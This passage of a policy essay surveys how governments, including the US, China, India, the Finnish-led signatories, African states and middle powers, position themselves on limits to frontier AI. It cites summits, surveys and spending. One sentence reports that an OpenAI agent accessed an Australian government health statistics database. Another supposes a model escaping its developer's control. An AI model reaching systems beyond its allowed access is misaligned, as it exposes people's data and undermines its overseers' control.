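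Later that week, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the term AI and his administration now uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The Chinese text uses "AI" in the same places. Both texts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits rather than a negotiation over limits, and in the quoted passages neither government promises to slow anything down.

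Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on its security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But they agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

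How much China would accept if the United States made a serious offer is unclear. Trump said in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi sounded more cooperative when he spoke beside Trump a few hours later. But Xi risks little by sounding cooperative while Trump is refusing, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. Xi's language could reflect a sincere interest in limits or an attempt to look responsible while asking for chips.

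### India's right to its own models

India's position has changed little since the Paris summit of February 2025. At the summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for shared governance and standards, open-source systems and technology suited to local needs. According to Uribe Terán, Modi also warned against fears of machines becoming superior to humans, which suggests that he was not seeking a limit on superintelligence.

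A year later India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which is voluntary and deals mainly with spreading computing power, skills and useful applications. The leading AI countries could sign it easily because it did not require them to stop training any models or hand over any chips.

In September India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN that each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem, including "the development of its own models". A common ceiling fits this position reasonably well, provided it is high enough for a useful national model. The MIRI drafts don't, because they would let American companies keep running models that nobody in India could legally match. India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty over a similar imbalance.

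### Twenty countries ask for control

The strongest support for limits comes from a group that Finland and Norway organised. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

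The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The thresholds are the closest these governments come to a limit on frontier AI. Crossing one would lead to a meeting, but the call does not specify what the meeting could decide. The most advanced developer would normally reach each threshold first, so its government would have to answer questions before any other government did. This is a weak form of having leaders stop first, and it does not require separate dates for rich and poor countries.

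The call also says governments should manage the risks without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. India wants more than access to benefits, because a country can use an American medical model without any right to build its own. The wording was presumably broad enough for Kenya and the Emirates to sign the same text.

The original list did not include France, Japan, South Korea, Brazil or India, although French President Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN that week. Governments have since gone a little further. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that in Paris on 9 November, Finland, other governments and several AI companies promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to alert one another when something goes badly wrong.

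The European Union's AI Act already requires developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model to assess and reduce serious risks, but it still allows them to train the model. European leaders also want to catch up. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in Paris in 2025 that the "AI race is far from over", and she signed the Finnish call nineteen months later. The two positions are compatible if Europe expects to race under the rules it is asking for, but they would conflict under a freeze.

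The two Gulf signatories have even less reason to see the call as a constraint. The Emirates could meet all of the call's testing requirements and still finish the data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, because the American companies that use the campus would have to do most of the testing.

### Africa and the developing countries at the UN

Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish call, but three days later Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly that his country refuses "to surrender our technological future to paranoia". He listed healthcare, education and farming among the things AI could improve, and accepted that people could also use it to wage war. In Santa Marta, Nigeria also asked for a slower fossil fuel phase-down, so it may distrust restrictions that come before development.

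The African Union's continental AI strategy, which ministers endorsed in 2024, concentrates on using AI for development. It covers infrastructure, data, skills and protection from harm, but sets no limits on frontier training. This is not surprising, since hardly anyone in Africa could reach such a limit.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cite estimates that more than 150 countries have none of the large computing hubs used for AI. American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. The paper also says that 118 countries take no part in existing international initiatives on governing AI. Those governments can reasonably want a place in the negotiations before they take a position on what to limit.

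Most of the September statements from developing countries were about access to AI and a say in its rules. Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo supported a proposed fund to build AI skills and infrastructure.

Congo and South Africa also mentioned their minerals, which looks like a reminder that they have something to bargain with. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but its supply would be hard to use as a threat. Chips need very little cobalt, and Congo can't easily withhold it from data centres without also withholding it from makers of electric cars.

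The main UN forum for these demands, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, cannot settle them because member states designed it for discussion, not negotiation. They also gave it no new money from the regular UN budget. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called at the opening for worldwide controls and for better access for the billions of people who cannot yet use the technology. The dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027.

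Interest is growing quickly. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that 128 of the 194 September speeches mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. But developing countries don't share one position. The G77, their main negotiating group at the UN, includes five of the countries that signed the Finnish call, and also Nigeria and Argentina. It can agree on access and representation much more easily than on a ceiling.

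### Comparisons with nuclear and climate rules

Officials who compare AI with an older danger usually choose nuclear technology. Guterres told the Security Council in November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wants independent oversight, common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks.

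Of his examples, aviation is the most favorable to latecomers. American and Brazilian airliners have to meet much the same safety standards, and Brazil's Embraer became a major manufacturer under them. Nuclear technology is the least favorable, because the NPT's ranking of states has no end date.

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) likens Western leaders' campaign for AI controls to the early nuclear arms treaties. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. He once chaired the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates rules for banks, so he may be thinking of financial regulation as much as arms control. Banking standards are a more flexible model, since they require extra capital from the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage.

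Comparisons with climate rules are rarer. Guterres compared only the dangers when he named runaway AI, climate change and inequality as the three existential threats before the General Assembly opened. Camelli and de Mooij argue that cooperation on climate change advanced only once governments brought scattered efforts into a single framework, and they recommend one for AI that covers risks, access and compatible laws together. Their plan includes shared computing power and a voluntary fund, though the history of climate finance gives reason to worry about relying on voluntary contributions.

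### What people outside the leading states think

Surveys provide only a little evidence about limits. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults, 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models. YouGov did the survey for ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti runs. Respondents give up nothing by supporting a ban in a poll, so the result doesn't show whether Britons would still accept one if it meant worse products or if other countries ignored it.

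Broader surveys cover feelings about AI and its regulation instead. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited. Most of the rest felt both equally. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, so Indians might prefer national rules to foreign ones, but Pew did not ask them to choose.

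The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation. People in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI (57%) than people in advanced ones (39%), which fits what their governments say at the UN. No large survey seems to have asked people in Nigeria, Indonesia or India whether they would support a pause, so it is unclear whether most Nigerians share Shettima's view.

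### What the same governments are building

Statements at the UN commit governments to little, so spending might be better evidence of what they want. China set up a third state fund for its chip industry in 2024, with about $47 billion. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in 2025. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* describes a plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a non-profit European programme to develop frontier models. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Valtonen, puts computing capacity first among the things Europe needs.

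India is spending much less. In 2024 its government approved about $1.2 billion over five years for a national AI programme, or around $250 million a year. Renting 1% of the world's AI chips would cost about fourteen times that annual amount. Indian officials are defending a right to build frontier models well before the government is funding one. Refusing to give up that right is still rational, because a treaty might last for decades.

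African leaders who met in Kigali in 2025 proposed a $60 billion AI fund. The figure is a target, and most of the money would have to come from elsewhere.

A government that builds AI may still want limits on it. If it expects an unrestrained race, it may build because it can't get a limit. Building also improves its position if negotiations start, as battleships did for Japan in 1922. Europe could build a frontier model as a substitute for a treaty or to get better terms in one, and the spending would look the same in both cases.

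The Finnish call requires nothing of the governments that signed it. A signature would mean much more if the government also gave something up, as the Emirates would by inviting international inspectors into the Abu Dhabi campus.

### Whether middle powers should want limits most

There is a good argument that middle-sized countries should be the strongest supporters of a limit. If a model helps somebody build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control, the harm could spread beyond the country that trained it. Australia can't order OpenAI to stop, gets little of its revenue, and has no frontier programme of its own. A limit would protect Australians about as well as Americans, and Australians would give up much less.

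Australia has already experienced this on a small scale. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. He had signed the Finnish call two days earlier. Dar told the Council that the risks "would be borne by all" and that a handful of companies or governments should therefore not decide how to manage them.

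Middle powers also fear being cut off from frontier models, which makes strict limits less attractive to them. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend its most capable models under export controls, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Macron thought it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger, but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. A government worried about access has reason to want its own models, and a low ceiling on capability would stop it from building good ones.

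According to a memo described by Uppsala University (2026), a mid-sized economy can either rely on foreign systems and accept that their owners may withhold them, or avoid those systems and risk falling behind for good. The memo proposes that such countries pool their computing power, energy, data and researchers to develop competitive models together. *Blueprint for multinational AI development (2025)* makes a similar case and argues that pooled computing power could probably produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment.

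It also points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for California years ago, so it counts the researchers a joint laboratory might try to attract, not those who are available. A successful laboratory would add another developer at the frontier and make any later agreement harder to verify.

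The usual objection to the middle-power argument is that these countries can't impose a limit on anyone. Muhammad Amir accepts this in the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, but thinks they can draft rules that rivals would not propose to each other. He recommends starting with human authorisation of lethal force and crisis channels between the major powers. In his view, a country benefits from following such rules whatever its rivals do, so the rules require much less trust than a pause.

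The United States and China have since started on both, with their incident channel and the agreement in Shenzhen. This supports Amir's guess about which restraints would come first. It gives less support to his view of middle powers, since the two countries reached these agreements directly. He is also a little too optimistic that the rules enforce themselves, because generals know that a military that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

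Middle powers have some means of pressure. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to exclude AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. If the whole European Union did this, OpenAI or Anthropic would lose a good deal of revenue. But an excluded company could still train its models in Texas, and Europeans would lose the use of them.

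Chip supply is a stronger lever. The Dutch prime minister signed the Finnish call, and the chip-machine maker ASML is based in his country. The Netherlands could in principle stop ASML from supplying factories that sell to any developer above an agreed ceiling. But ASML depends on American components, and the Dutch government has so far restricted its sales to China largely under American pressure. It has never tried to use ASML against the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also control essential parts of the supply chain, but all three rely on American protection, and Taiwan and South Korea depend heavily on chip exports.
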